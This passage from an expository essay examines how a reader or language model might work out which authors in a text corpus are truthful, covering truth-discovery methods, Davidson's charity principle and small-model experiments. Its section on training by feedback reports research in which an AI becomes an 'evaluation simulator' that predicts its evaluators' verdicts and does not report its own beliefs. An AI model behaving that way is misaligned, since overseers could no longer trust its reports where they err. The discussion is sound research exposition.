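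Now suppose the learner knows that exactly one claim in the collection is false. Every pair must then contain that claim, and two different pairs are enough to identify it. This knowledge rules out the reverse labeling, in which one claim is true and all the others are false. Li, Jiang and colleagues characterize exactly which sets of possible labelings a learner can tell apart in this way.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar result about meaning. A system can learn from text alone which expressions mean the same thing, using assertions in the text as indirect clues, if the language satisfies a strong condition called semantic transparency. Without such a condition, the task can become uncomputable.

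### Learning from true statements alone

A different theorem concerns readers who see only true text. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether an algorithm can detect when a language model produces false statements. They represent each possible world by its "language", the set of all statements that are true in it. The detector has a countable list of possible worlds and can check whether any given statement is true in any of them, but it doesn't know which world is real. It sees a stream of statements that are all true in the real world, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce any given statement. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, it always answers correctly whether everything the model produces is true.

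Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed in every world on the list, for every model and every order of statements, if and only if an algorithm could identify the real world from the same stream. By a 1980 theorem of Dana Angluin, this requires each world to have a finite "tell-tale" set of true statements. If all the statements in this set are also true in another world on the list, that world's truths cannot be only some of the first world's truths.

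In one example where this fails, the claims are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Only the first $n$ claims are true in world $n$, and every claim is true in one further world. Suppose a model produces every claim. An adversary can repeat claim 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because the stream fits world 1, where the model's other claims are false. The adversary then does the same with claim 2, and continues through the list. The complete stream contains every claim, so it fits the world in which all claims are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has reported hallucinations infinitely often, so it fails in that world.

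Detection becomes possible for any countable list of worlds if the stream eventually contains every statement, each labeled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it reaches a statement labeled false that the model would produce. In world $n$, for instance, claim $n+1$ will eventually appear labeled false. The theorem doesn't show that a few labels are enough, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs.

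This result concerns a different problem from the two-worlds argument, so it doesn't prove that argument. Detection is difficult here because one world's truths can include all of another's, so true statements never rule out the larger world. In the two-worlds argument, the worlds have opposite answers, so a reader who knew that a single sentence about a disputed question was true could tell which world was real. Web text doesn't come with that guarantee, and Karbasi and colleagues deliberately exclude false training data from their model. Their theorem implies that even removing every unreliable author from a corpus wouldn't always let a reader determine which further claims are true.

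### Training by feedback

Labels create a different problem when the person providing them can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues study how to train an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. The system might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict the evaluator's verdict, in which case Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator.

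Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares a reward for true answers with a reward for matching the evaluator, which favor the same behavior throughout training but different behavior where the evaluator errs. For example, engineers might correctly label thousands of simple programs as working or faulty. A system that detects faults and a system that predicts the engineers' labels would score equally well until they were tested on a program with a fault too subtle for the engineers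 to notice.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can predict those mistakes, then under some technical conditions every optimal system is an evaluation simulator.

Like the two-worlds argument, the main theorem involves two possibilities that fit all the data. But the data are feedback on a system's answers rather than unlabeled text, and the theorem concerns whether the system reports its beliefs, not whether the data could have given it accurate ones. Friedl and colleagues show that under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable system with enough information will have true beliefs, so its honest answers will be true. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that a model trained on web text can work out which authors are reliable.

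Even correct labels may not determine whether a model learns to answer truthfully. Suppose a developer correctly labels all $K$ vaccine questions, and group A turns out to be right. The labels distinguish A from B on these questions. But a model could match every label by learning either to answer truthfully or to answer as the developer would, and the labels don't determine which of these it will do on new questions.

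The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible but does not give its probability. Real training methods may also favor one kind of system over another, which would violate the indifference assumption. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to create such a preference by training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it the quality of each. The aim is for the deployed model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This requires the model to generalize correctly to an evaluator better than any it had in training.

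### How far the text can narrow the choice

Under the two-worlds argument, the text can still rule out most of the possibilities. Twenty yes-or-no questions have $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sets of answers. If a reader finds two consistent groups that disagree on all twenty, and assumes that one of them is right throughout, only two sets remain. The reader can then choose between them with one further yes-or-no fact.

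In the terms of Li, Jiang and colleagues, the claims form a network in which a link joins any two claims of which exactly one is true. Once the reader knows whether one claim is true, the links settle every claim connected to it, so one unknown bit remains for each separate part of the network. If the reader assumes only that each question has one right answer, the twenty questions form twenty separate parts, which leaves twenty bits. Assuming also that one group is always right links each of A's answers to all of B's, including those to other questions, which leaves one bit.

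If the questions instead cover four subjects, each with its own pair of groups, and nothing links the subjects, there are $2^4 = 16$ possibilities, and the reader needs four yes-or-no facts to pick out the right one. If there are fifty consistent groups instead of two, and one of them is always right, the reader needs at least six.

The text alone isn't enough to confirm that one of the groups is right. Both may be wrong about some questions, or A may be right about side effects and B about effectiveness. If a question has more than two possible answers, the true one may not appear in the text. But where it is reasonable to assume that one group is right, very little outside information can help a lot. Della Penna and Reid describe how a few trusted answers can identify some of the reliable members of a crowd, whose answers to other questions then help to identify others.

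## Assumptions and small amounts of labeling that settle which type is truthful

When two groups of authors contradict each other, their text can be the same whichever group is right. To know which group to trust, a reader therefore needs either an assumption about how authors behave or a few answers from outside the text. Different assumptions can favor opposite groups, even when each sounds reasonable.

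### Most authors are right

The simplest assumption is that authors are usually right about the disputed questions. Suppose 70% of authors belong to group A and 30% to group B, and the two groups disagree on every disputed question. Authors are then right 70% of the time on average if group A is right, and 30% if group B is right. A reader who assumes that this average is above one half can rule out group B.

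Condorcet's jury theorem applies this assumption to single questions. As *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains, the majority of a large crowd will probably be right even if its members are on average only slightly more accurate than chance. If 101 people err independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. With 10,001 people, the same result requires each person to be right only 51% of the time. But if everyone copies one person who is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

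The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can understand other people without assuming that they are mostly right. He imagined an interpreter facing an unknown language without a dictionary. The interpreter can't work out what the speakers' words mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what their words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* entry, his solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should assume, wherever plausible, that speakers believe what the interpreter considers true. If someone often makes the same sounds near rabbits, the interpreter starts by supposing that the sounds are about rabbits. On this view, a speaker who seems wrong about everything has probably been misunderstood. The principle allows for particular mistakes, but Ludwig notes in *Rationality, Language,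 and the Principle of Charity* that we can recognize irrational beliefs and actions only against a background of reasonable ones.

Davidson went further and claimed that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Pritchard (2013), in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, examines two arguments for this. In the first, Davidson imagines an omniscient interpreter who also uses charity. This interpreter would find that most of our beliefs agree with the interpreter's own, which are all true. Ludwig objected that one could equally imagine an "omnignorant" interpreter, who is mostly wrong about the world, and conclude that most of our beliefs are false. Davidson later regretted using the example. The second argument, which Pritchard considers more important, is that in the most basic cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. People who regularly react to rabbits, and to each other's reactions,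 therefore can't be systematically wrong that they are seeing rabbits.

Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't settle disputes like the one about vaccines, because it covers only plain beliefs, which groups A and B probably share. Suppose each author makes 100 claims, of which 95 are undisputed and true. A group that is wrong about all five disputed claims is still right 95% of the time, so charity is compatible with either group being right. Davidson's interpreter can also see the rabbit, while a reader who has only text can check whether an author's beliefs fit together but can't compare them with the author's surroundings.

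The majority assumption fails when a mistake is more common than the truth. Crowds often vote that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, though the capital is Harrisburg. Li and colleagues report that the most common height for Mount Everest in the top web search results was 29,035 feet. They counted this as an error and the 29,029 feet on Wikipedia as correct.

### Errors scatter while truths coincide

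Truthful authors can be a minority and still give the most common answer if unreliable authors make different mistakes. Suppose 100 authors state the year a bridge opened. Twenty know the year, and the other 80 each pick one of 40 wrong years at random. The correct year gets 20 votes, while each wrong year gets two on average and rarely more than seven.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of authors who give the true answer, and suppose the rest spread evenly over $n$ false answers. The true answer is expected to lead if

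$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 40 possible wrong years, 2.5% of authors are enough in expectation, though a small crowd needs a larger margin to allow for chance. With only one possible false answer, as in a yes-or-no question, the condition becomes $p > 1/2$, which is the majority assumption again.

Scattered errors can still help with yes-or-no questions if the reader compares whole sets of answers. Suppose 100 authors answer the same ten questions. Twenty of them give identical answers, and the other 80 contradict those answers 70% of the time, independently on each question. On any one question, about 56 authors disagree with the twenty and 44 are on their side, so under the majority assumption the twenty are wrong. But the twenty agree on all ten answers, while the most common set of ten answers among the other 80 comes from only about two authors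 ($80 \times 0.7^{10} \approx 2.3$).

A reader who assumes that only true answers coincide across many questions will trust the twenty authors who agree with each other, while one who assumes that most authors are right will trust the majority on each question. Both assumptions can explain the text. Either the twenty are right and the other 80 are careless, or the twenty are wrong, in which case they may all have copied one bad source and the other 80 are right 70% of the time. The choice depends on whether the reader finds widespread carelessness or a shared false source more believable.

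For numerical answers, *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) develops a similar idea as the "Anna Karenina principle", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ. The method identifies poor workers by how far their answers are from everyone else's. Let $f_i$ be author $i$'s mean squared error. If errors average out to zero and are unrelated between authors, the expected squared difference between two authors' answers is

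$$d_{ij} = f_i + f_j .$$

Suppose three authors have mean squared errors of 1, 1 and 16. The mean squared difference between the first two authors' answers is 2, and between the third author's answers and either of the others' it is 17. The reader can recover the third author's error as $(17 + 17 - 2)/2 = 16$ without knowing any true answer. But if all three also overestimate everything by 10, their differences stay the same, so the reader will not notice the shared error.

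Copying causes the same failure. If 25 of the 80 ignorant authors in the bridge example take their date from one mistaken plaque, that date beats the correct one by 25 votes to 20. Methods that discount suspected copies also need assumptions. For example, the method of Dong and colleagues requires a prior probability that two sources are dependent, according to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014).

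### Some claims can be checked inside the text

A reader can check some claims without trusting their authors, for example by verifying that 17 × 24 is 408 or running a program to see whether it works. A reader can also check a forecast if authors on both sides later report the same outcome. The reader must still believe that report, but this is easier when some of the authors making it had predicted otherwise.

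Suppose group A gets 98% of its sums right and group B gets 80% right. This record is part of the text, so it is the same whichever group is right about vaccines. To use it as evidence about vaccines, the reader must assume that the group that is more reliable on checkable claims is also more reliable on other claims. That assumption rules out B being right about vaccines. It is close to the source consistency assumption in truth discovery.

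Computer code contains many checkable claims called assertions, which are lines stating that some condition holds at that point in a program. When Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied what a system could learn from text without access to the world, they assumed that programmers write more true assertions than false ones. A reader can test this assumption by running the programs, but can't test the equivalent assumption about sentences on vaccine safety.

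The reader can partly test whether reliability carries over by comparing two kinds of checkable claim, such as sums and forecasts. If 40 of the 50 authors with accurate sums also forecast well, compared with 15 of the 50 with inaccurate sums, this suggests a general habit of care, which may extend to medicine. But authors know that readers can check sums and forecasts, which gives them a reason to be careful that they lack when nobody can check. The correlation between checkable claims may therefore overstate how far reliability carries over to uncheckable ones.

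The assumption fails badly if unreliable authors get the checkable claims right. A company that sells a useless supplement may employ good accountants and programmers, while an excellent doctor may be careless with arithmetic. Forecasts are also easy to game. Someone with 32 websites can publish a different set of five yes-or-no forecasts on each, covering every possible combination. One site will get all five right, and if the owner deletes the other 31, readers will see a perfect record that required no knowledge.

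### Authors reveal what they expect others to say

People who know the answer to a question often also know that others get it wrong. Prelec and colleagues use this in a rule for single questions. They ask respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will vote, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

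Their introductory example treats each vote as the toss of a biased coin. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would vote "yes". Since it isn't, only 60% do. Respondents know both percentages but don't know which applies, so they predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. The actual share, 60%, is lower than predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular. "No" is also correct, although the majority votes "yes".

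The rule can also separate the two modeled surveys about Philadelphia and Columbia, which no method based only on votes and confidence can tell apart. The predictions break the tie:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Actual "yes" share | 67% | 67% |
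| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

A "yes" voter on Philadelphia, for instance, is two-thirds sure that "yes" is correct. If it is correct, 95% of people would vote "yes", and if it isn't, 67% would, so the voter predicts a "yes" share of $\frac{2}{3} \times 95\% + \frac{1}{3} \times 67\% \approx 86\%$.

To see why the rule works, let $v_1$ be the share who would vote "yes" if "yes" were true, and $v_0$ the share if "no" were true, with $v_1 > v_0$. A respondent who gives "yes" a probability of $c$ predicts

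$$c\,v_1 + (1-c)\,v_0 .$$

Each respondent's prediction lies between $v_0$ and $v_1$. If "yes" is true, the actual share is $v_1$, which is above the prediction of every respondent who isn't certain. If "no" is true, the actual share is $v_0$, which is below those predictions. The proof requires respondents to know roughly how people would vote in each case, but it doesn't require most of them to be right.

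In practice, people's predictions of how others will answer depend on their own answers roughly as the model requires. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* cites psychological research on the "false consensus effect", in which people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that this need not be a mistake, because a person's own opinion is a sample of one from the population.

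Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where respondents usually predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions gave the rule little information. Majority voting underpriced expensive art because everyone knew such works were rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. An average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

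Web authors rarely predict percentages, though phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" carry some of the same information. But conspiracy theorists also know that most people disagree with them. Suppose 80% of authors write that vaccines are safe and expect 90% to agree, while the 20% who write that vaccines are dangerous correctly expect 80% to disagree with them. The average prediction for "safe" is $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 88\%$, which is above the actual 80%. "Dangerous" is therefore surprisingly popular, even though it is false. The rule fails here because the authors' predictions reflect how well they know public opinion, not what they think people would write if the facts were different.

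Other failures can occur even with ideal respondents. Prelec and colleagues note that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* gives a counterexample with more than two possible answers, in which comparing average beliefs with predicted ones selects the wrong answer.

### Authors follow conversational norms

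People usually try to say things that they believe and that their listeners don't already know. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that because of these habits, the probabilities of text contain information about which sentences entail which others. A sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ if $y$ is true in every situation in which $x$ is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

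They start with an unrealistically simple speaker, who picks sentences uniformly at random from those that he or she believes. Let $p(xy)$ be the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$. If every possible state of belief occurs among the speakers, then

$$x \text{ entails } y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p(xy) = p(xx).$$

For example, suppose speakers are equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two cats, and can say only "John has no cats", "John has a cat" or "John has two cats". A speaker who believes he has two cats picks each of the last two sentences half the time. The probability of saying "two cats" twice is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$, and the probability of saying "two cats" and then "a cat" is the same, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". The probability of saying "a cat" twice is $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{12}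 = \frac{5}{12}$, but the probability of saying "a cat" and then "two cats" is only $\frac{1}{12}$, so "John has a cat" doesn't entail "John has two cats".

The more realistic speakers in the paper are "Gricean", after the philosopher Paul Grice. They prefer sentences that give the listener new information and cost little effort. If \$ marks the end of a text, the test becomes

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)} .$$

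Each side compares the probability of saying $y$ next with the probability of stopping. On the right, the speaker has already said $y$, so repeating it gives no information and only its cost matters. If $x$ entails $y$, saying $y$ after $x$ also gives no information, so the two sides are equal.

The theorem assumes a model that knows the exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting alone would take about $10^{10}$ training sentences, roughly as many as were used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about $10^{17}$. In simulations with seven utterances and three possible situations, even a simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two could partly distinguish entailed sentences from others.

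Recovering entailment doesn't reveal which sentences are true. It only requires speakers to say what they believe, and their beliefs can be wrong. "No vaccine has ever caused a death" entails that the measles vaccine has never caused one, whichever group is right about vaccine safety. But once entailments are known, one piece of outside information can settle several claims. One confirmed death from the measles vaccine would refute both claims, and any other claim that entails either of them. A reader who knows what sentences imply can also find authors who contradict themselves.

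The result depends on the norms. If the simple speakers picked uniformly among sentences they believed to be false, $p(xy) = p(xx)$ would mean that $y$ entails $x$, rather than that $x$ entails $y$.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later found another sort of reversal. It computed the Gricean score on sentence pairs that people had labeled for entailment, using language models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On four broad datasets, the score distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance, and usually better for models that predicted text more accurately. But entailed sentences tended to be more likely to follow, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Pairs that tested words such as "and" and "or" mostly matched the theory's prediction.

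This is probably because people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers do, for example when they explain something. In samples from six kinds of text, the preceding five sentences entailed the next one between 0.24% (Wikipedia) and 1.88% (a collection of news articles) of the time. Merrill and colleagues estimated that Gricean speakers would write an entailed sentence about once in 100,000 sentences. Real text does contain information about entailment, but someone who relied on the theory would have interpreted it in reverse. The researchers discovered the reversal because they had labeled examples.

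### A known fraction of the text is trustworthy

The reader could assume that some minimum share of the text comes from reliable authors, and assume nothing about the rest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what can be learned from $n$ data points when a share $\alpha$ comes from the distribution of interest and the others are arbitrary, possibly chosen by an adversary to mislead the learner.

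If $\alpha$ is above one half, the learner can give a single approximate answer, such as an estimate of the distribution's mean. At one half, this is impossible in general, because the fake data can look exactly like the real data but with a different mean. If reliable authors write only 20% of the text, the other 80% could contain four groups, each as large and internally consistent as the reliable one, and no method could guarantee picking the reliable group.

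It may still be possible to produce a short list of candidates, at least one of which is nearly correct. Charikar and colleagues call this *list-decodable learning*, a term that goes back to Balcan and colleagues in 2008. They look for lists with at most $1/\alpha$ entries, or with a length that grows no faster than some power of $1/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the first limit is five entries.

Such short lists are possible because an adversary's fake data can't bias the answer much if it resembles the real data, and if it is very different, it tends to form its own cluster, which the learner can separate from the rest. For a distribution whose spread is about $\sigma$, the method of Charikar and colleagues lists candidates for the mean, one of which has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing the reliable share $\alpha$ from 25% to 1%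 therefore makes the guaranteed error about five times larger. The method could also separate author types without modeling them all, by treating one type as real data and everything else as fake.

To choose from the list, the reader needs a small *verified* sample known to come from the reliable distribution. Charikar and colleagues call this the *semi-verified* model. With $m$ candidates, the number of verified points needed grows only in proportion to $\log m$, so choosing among 1,000 candidates takes roughly four times as many points as choosing among five.

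The connection also works in reverse. If a method needs $k$ verified points, the reader can draw groups of $k$ points from the untrusted data and run the method on each group. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = 3$, on average one group in 125 will be entirely reliable. A few hundred groups will probably include an entirely reliable one, though the reader won't know which.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a reliable minority can be enough for learning from human labels if some of the data is verified. Even when most workers in a crowd are adversarial and the others make errors at a limited rate, a learner can find an accurate cutoff rule, such as one that classifies every item above a certain value as positive.

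These guarantees depend on the assumed share of reliable authors. If the reader assumes that 20% of authors are reliable but only 2% are, the reliable group may be missing from the list, and the reader will use the verified sample to pick the least bad of several wrong candidates. The list can also be too coarse. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, and that a learner who used trusted data to choose from such a list inherited its errors. An imitator who copies reliable authors on everything except vaccine safety could be close enough to them that one candidate covers both. Finally, verified text helps only if it covers something on which the candidates differ, so even a thousand verified sentences about multiplication can't distinguish two groups that both multiply correctly.

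### A few labels

Suppose a reader has already separated the authors into two groups and assumes that one group is right 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time, but doesn't know which is which. The reader then checks randomly chosen claims by group A. By Bayes' rule, each true claim multiplies the odds that A is the more reliable group by $0.9/0.3 = 3$, and each false claim divides them by $0.7/0.1 = 7$.

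| Result of checking group A's claims | Odds that A is the reliable group, starting from even |
|---|---|
| 1 true | 3 to 1 |
| 5 true | 243 to 1 |
| 4 true, 1 false | about 12 to 1 |
| 3 true, 2 false | about 1 to 2 |

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Once the reader has separated the authors into groups, five checks provide as much evidence about which group is reliable for a million authors as for a hundred.

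The reader needs fewer labels if they choose questions on which the groups disagree. Suppose a random member of each group answers the same yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If A is the reliable group, its member is right and B's is wrong with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. If B is the reliable group, the same outcome has probability $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$. One label in A's favor on such a question multiplies the odds that A is the reliable group by 21, and two multiply them by 441.

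Groups with similar accuracy require many more labels. If one group is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, a true claim multiplies the odds by 1.2 and a false one by 0.8. Reaching odds of 243 to 1 then takes about 270 randomly chosen claims on average, compared with about seven for accuracies of 90% and 30%. More groups also make the task harder. If one of fifty groups is right 90% of the time and the rest 30%, the odds start at 49 to 1 against any given group being the accurate one. Five true claims from a group bring its odds to only about 5 to 1 in favor.

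The calculation treats each checked claim as independent evidence. If a group copied five true claims from one encyclopedia article, the five may be little better evidence than one, and the odds could be nearer to 3 to 1 than 243 to 1. The labels must also come from the subjects where the reader wants to trust the group. Five correct claims about birthplaces show that a group is reliable about birthplaces, but trusting it about vaccines again requires assuming that reliability carries over from one subject to another.

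Occasional labeling mistakes do limited damage if they are random. If the person checking the claims gets 10% of the labels wrong, the reliable group's claims receive a "true" label 82% of the time and the unreliable group's 34% of the time. Each "true" label then multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and five give roughly 82 to 1. Systematic mistakes are much worse. If the checker looks up every answer on a website run by group B, the labels favor B whether or not it is right, and more labels only make the reader more confident in B.

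## What small models learn from corpora with known true and false authors

A reader can decide which assumption to make about authors, but nobody decides this for a language model during training. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model ends up favoring the majority, the most consistent authors or neither. Web text is poorly suited to these experiments because nobody has a complete list of its true claims. Several researchers have instead trained small models on artificial text, choosing which claims were true and which authors would get them wrong.

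### Arithmetic by named agents

In 2023, Joshi and colleagues used arithmetic to test the second part of their persona hypothesis, that a model can separate truthful authors from others only if the truthful ones have something in common. They invented operators, gave each two possible meanings, and randomly picked one of the two to count as true. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, the true result of applying it to 3 and 2 is 5 and the false result is 1.

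Every line of their corpus names an agent and then states an equation. Truthful agents use the true meaning of each operator with probability between 0.8 and 1, and untruthful agents with probability between 0 and 0.2. The researchers trained four-layer transformers, small versions of the neural networks behind most language models, to predict these lines.

One experiment had four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In the version with a shared persona, agents A and B were truthful about every operator, and C and D were untruthful about every operator. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was reliable in general. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict whether the model was about to give a true answer. They used half of the operators for training and the other half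 for testing. The probe did better with a shared persona for every number of operators, and its results varied more without a shared persona.

Another experiment tested whether a model would extend an agent's habits to an operator it had never seen the agent use. Agents A, B and C used all four operators in the training text, while D, E, F and G used only three. When there was a shared persona, A and B were truthful and C was not. G had been truthful about all three of its operators, so a reader who grouped G with A and B would expect G to use the true meaning of the fourth about 90% of the time. The model favored the true answer for G and the false one for D, which had been untruthful about all three of its operators. Its answers for E and F, which had mixed records, varied much more between runs.

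In the version without a shared persona, A, B and C were each truthful about only two of the four operators. The model then favored the false answer for G, although G was the most truthful of the new agents. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the agent with the record closest to G's, which was wrong about the fourth operator. The successful version therefore depended heavily on source consistency, which the researchers built into the corpus.

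Joshi and colleagues also labeled each equation with the name of the agent that produced it. Each agent produced thousands of equations per operator, so simply counting would give an accurate estimate of each agent's habits. Someone reading unsigned web pages would first have to work out which claims share an author. They acknowledge this limitation, but point to other evidence that language models can infer properties of an agent from text.

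The experiments test whether a model can separate truthful authors from untruthful ones, not whether it can tell which group is truthful. The words "true" and "false" never appear in the training text, and the researchers assigned them to the two meanings at random. In the experiment with four agents, swapping the words would make A and B the untruthful pair and C and D the truthful pair without changing any equations, and the new rates would still fit the original design. A model can therefore learn that A resembles B, but only the researchers' labels identify A and B as the truthful pair.

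Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations just before it answered, so the activations didn't single out the truth either. Accuracy was 92–100% for the true answer and 79–96% for the false one, whichever of the four new agents the equation named. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent. Both answers were equally easy to compute in their corpus, and they leave open whether truths in real text are simpler.

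### Facts that are true or false in pairs

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed the authors' names, so their model has to infer from one claim whether the next is likely to be true. They were partly motivated by counts suggesting that false statements cluster in the same news articles.

Each training example consists of a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the researchers draw both at random from all $n$ attributes. Each example is like a short document by an unnamed author who either knows both facts or guesses both.

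To see why a model would benefit from tracking which kind of example it is reading, suppose it has already memorized the correct attributes. Its loss on $y'$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to the attribute that actually came next. If it ignores the first fact, it should give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the remaining $1-\rho$ over all the attributes. When $n$ is large, the average loss is then

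$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{n} = H_2(\rho) + (1-\rho)\log_2 n,$$

where $H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which kind of example it is. A model that knows the kind has no loss on true examples and a loss of $\log_2 n$ on random ones, for an average of $(1-\rho)\log_2 n$. Knowing the kind therefore saves exactly $H_2(\rho)$ bits. The saving is 1 bit if half of the examples are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

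The model can get nearly all of this saving because the first fact is almost enough to tell whether the example is true or random. A wrong first attribute proves that the example is random. A random choice among 512 attributes is correct only once in 512 times, so a correct first attribute makes it very likely that the example is true.

#### How one layer can detect a false fact

Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that averages contributions from the words so far, adds the result to the current word and rescales the total to a fixed length. After training, each subject contributes a positive signal for its correct attribute and a negative signal for itself. Each attribute likewise contributes a positive signal for the subject it belongs to and a negative signal for itself.

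If the text begins "France, Paris", the contributions cancel:

$$(-\text{France} + \text{Paris}) + (\text{France} - \text{Paris}) = 0.$$

If it begins "France, Rome", they don't:

$$(-\text{France} + \text{Paris}) + (\text{Italy} - \text{Rome}) \neq 0.$$

The rescaling step makes the model less confident when there are leftover signals. Suppose there are 20 subjects and 20 attributes, all the signals have equal strength, and word position has a negligible effect. If the next subject is Japan and the first fact was true, Tokyo alone has the highest score and gets a probability of about 60%. After "France, Rome", the leftover signals make the total longer, so rescaling it to the fixed length weakens the signal for Tokyo. Paris also gets the same score as Tokyo, and Tokyo's probability falls to about 26%.

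This mechanism requires rescaling. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can separate true from false facts at the first attribute when a model with this structure includes the rescaling step, but not without it.

#### Memorizing first, separating later

The researchers also trained models whose word representations and attention could change during training. The main runs used 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples were true. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorized the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability near 1, even after a false first fact. A linear classifier could not distinguish true from false contexts until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false fact.

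One would expect this order, because with these settings memorizing the facts reduces the loss by about 8.8 bits per attribute, while tracking truth reduces it by another 0.08 bits on the second attribute. The separation took longer to appear when false examples were rarer. It still appeared when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were.

Small transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same phases. For that test, Ravfogel and colleagues joined true statements to other true statements and false statements to other false ones, using one relation at a time, such as where people work.

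The design includes both persistent author types and scattered errors. "True" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. Since wrong attributes are random, the correct one is the most common for any $\rho$ above zero, even if most examples are false. The model can therefore use the corpus to identify which type is reliable, as well as to separate the types, because only reliable examples keep repeating the same answers.

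Suppose instead that all false examples about a subject gave the same wrong attribute. Tracking the kind of example would still save $H_2(\rho)$ bits, because a model could predict both kinds perfectly given the kind. But if half of the examples were false, exchanging the true and false attributes would leave the distribution of text unchanged, so the model could not identify the reliable type. Ravfogel and colleagues chose random errors for simplicity and note that real falsehoods have their own distribution.

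### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and coherent errors. Each main corpus contains 5,000 math problems, and every problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contain random errors. In another, they follow one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$.

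A model that only counted solutions to each problem would have no basis for favoring the correct one, so any preference must come from patterns across problems. The correct method works on all of them, while random errors follow no rule that would help predict the next error.

#### Measuring a preference for the truth

Researchers often test such models by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one. This can make a model seem more likely to be right than wrong when it isn't. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and ten wrong solutions 5% each, the correct solution is ten times as likely as any wrong one, but the wrong ones together are just as likely as the correct one.

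Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have produced:

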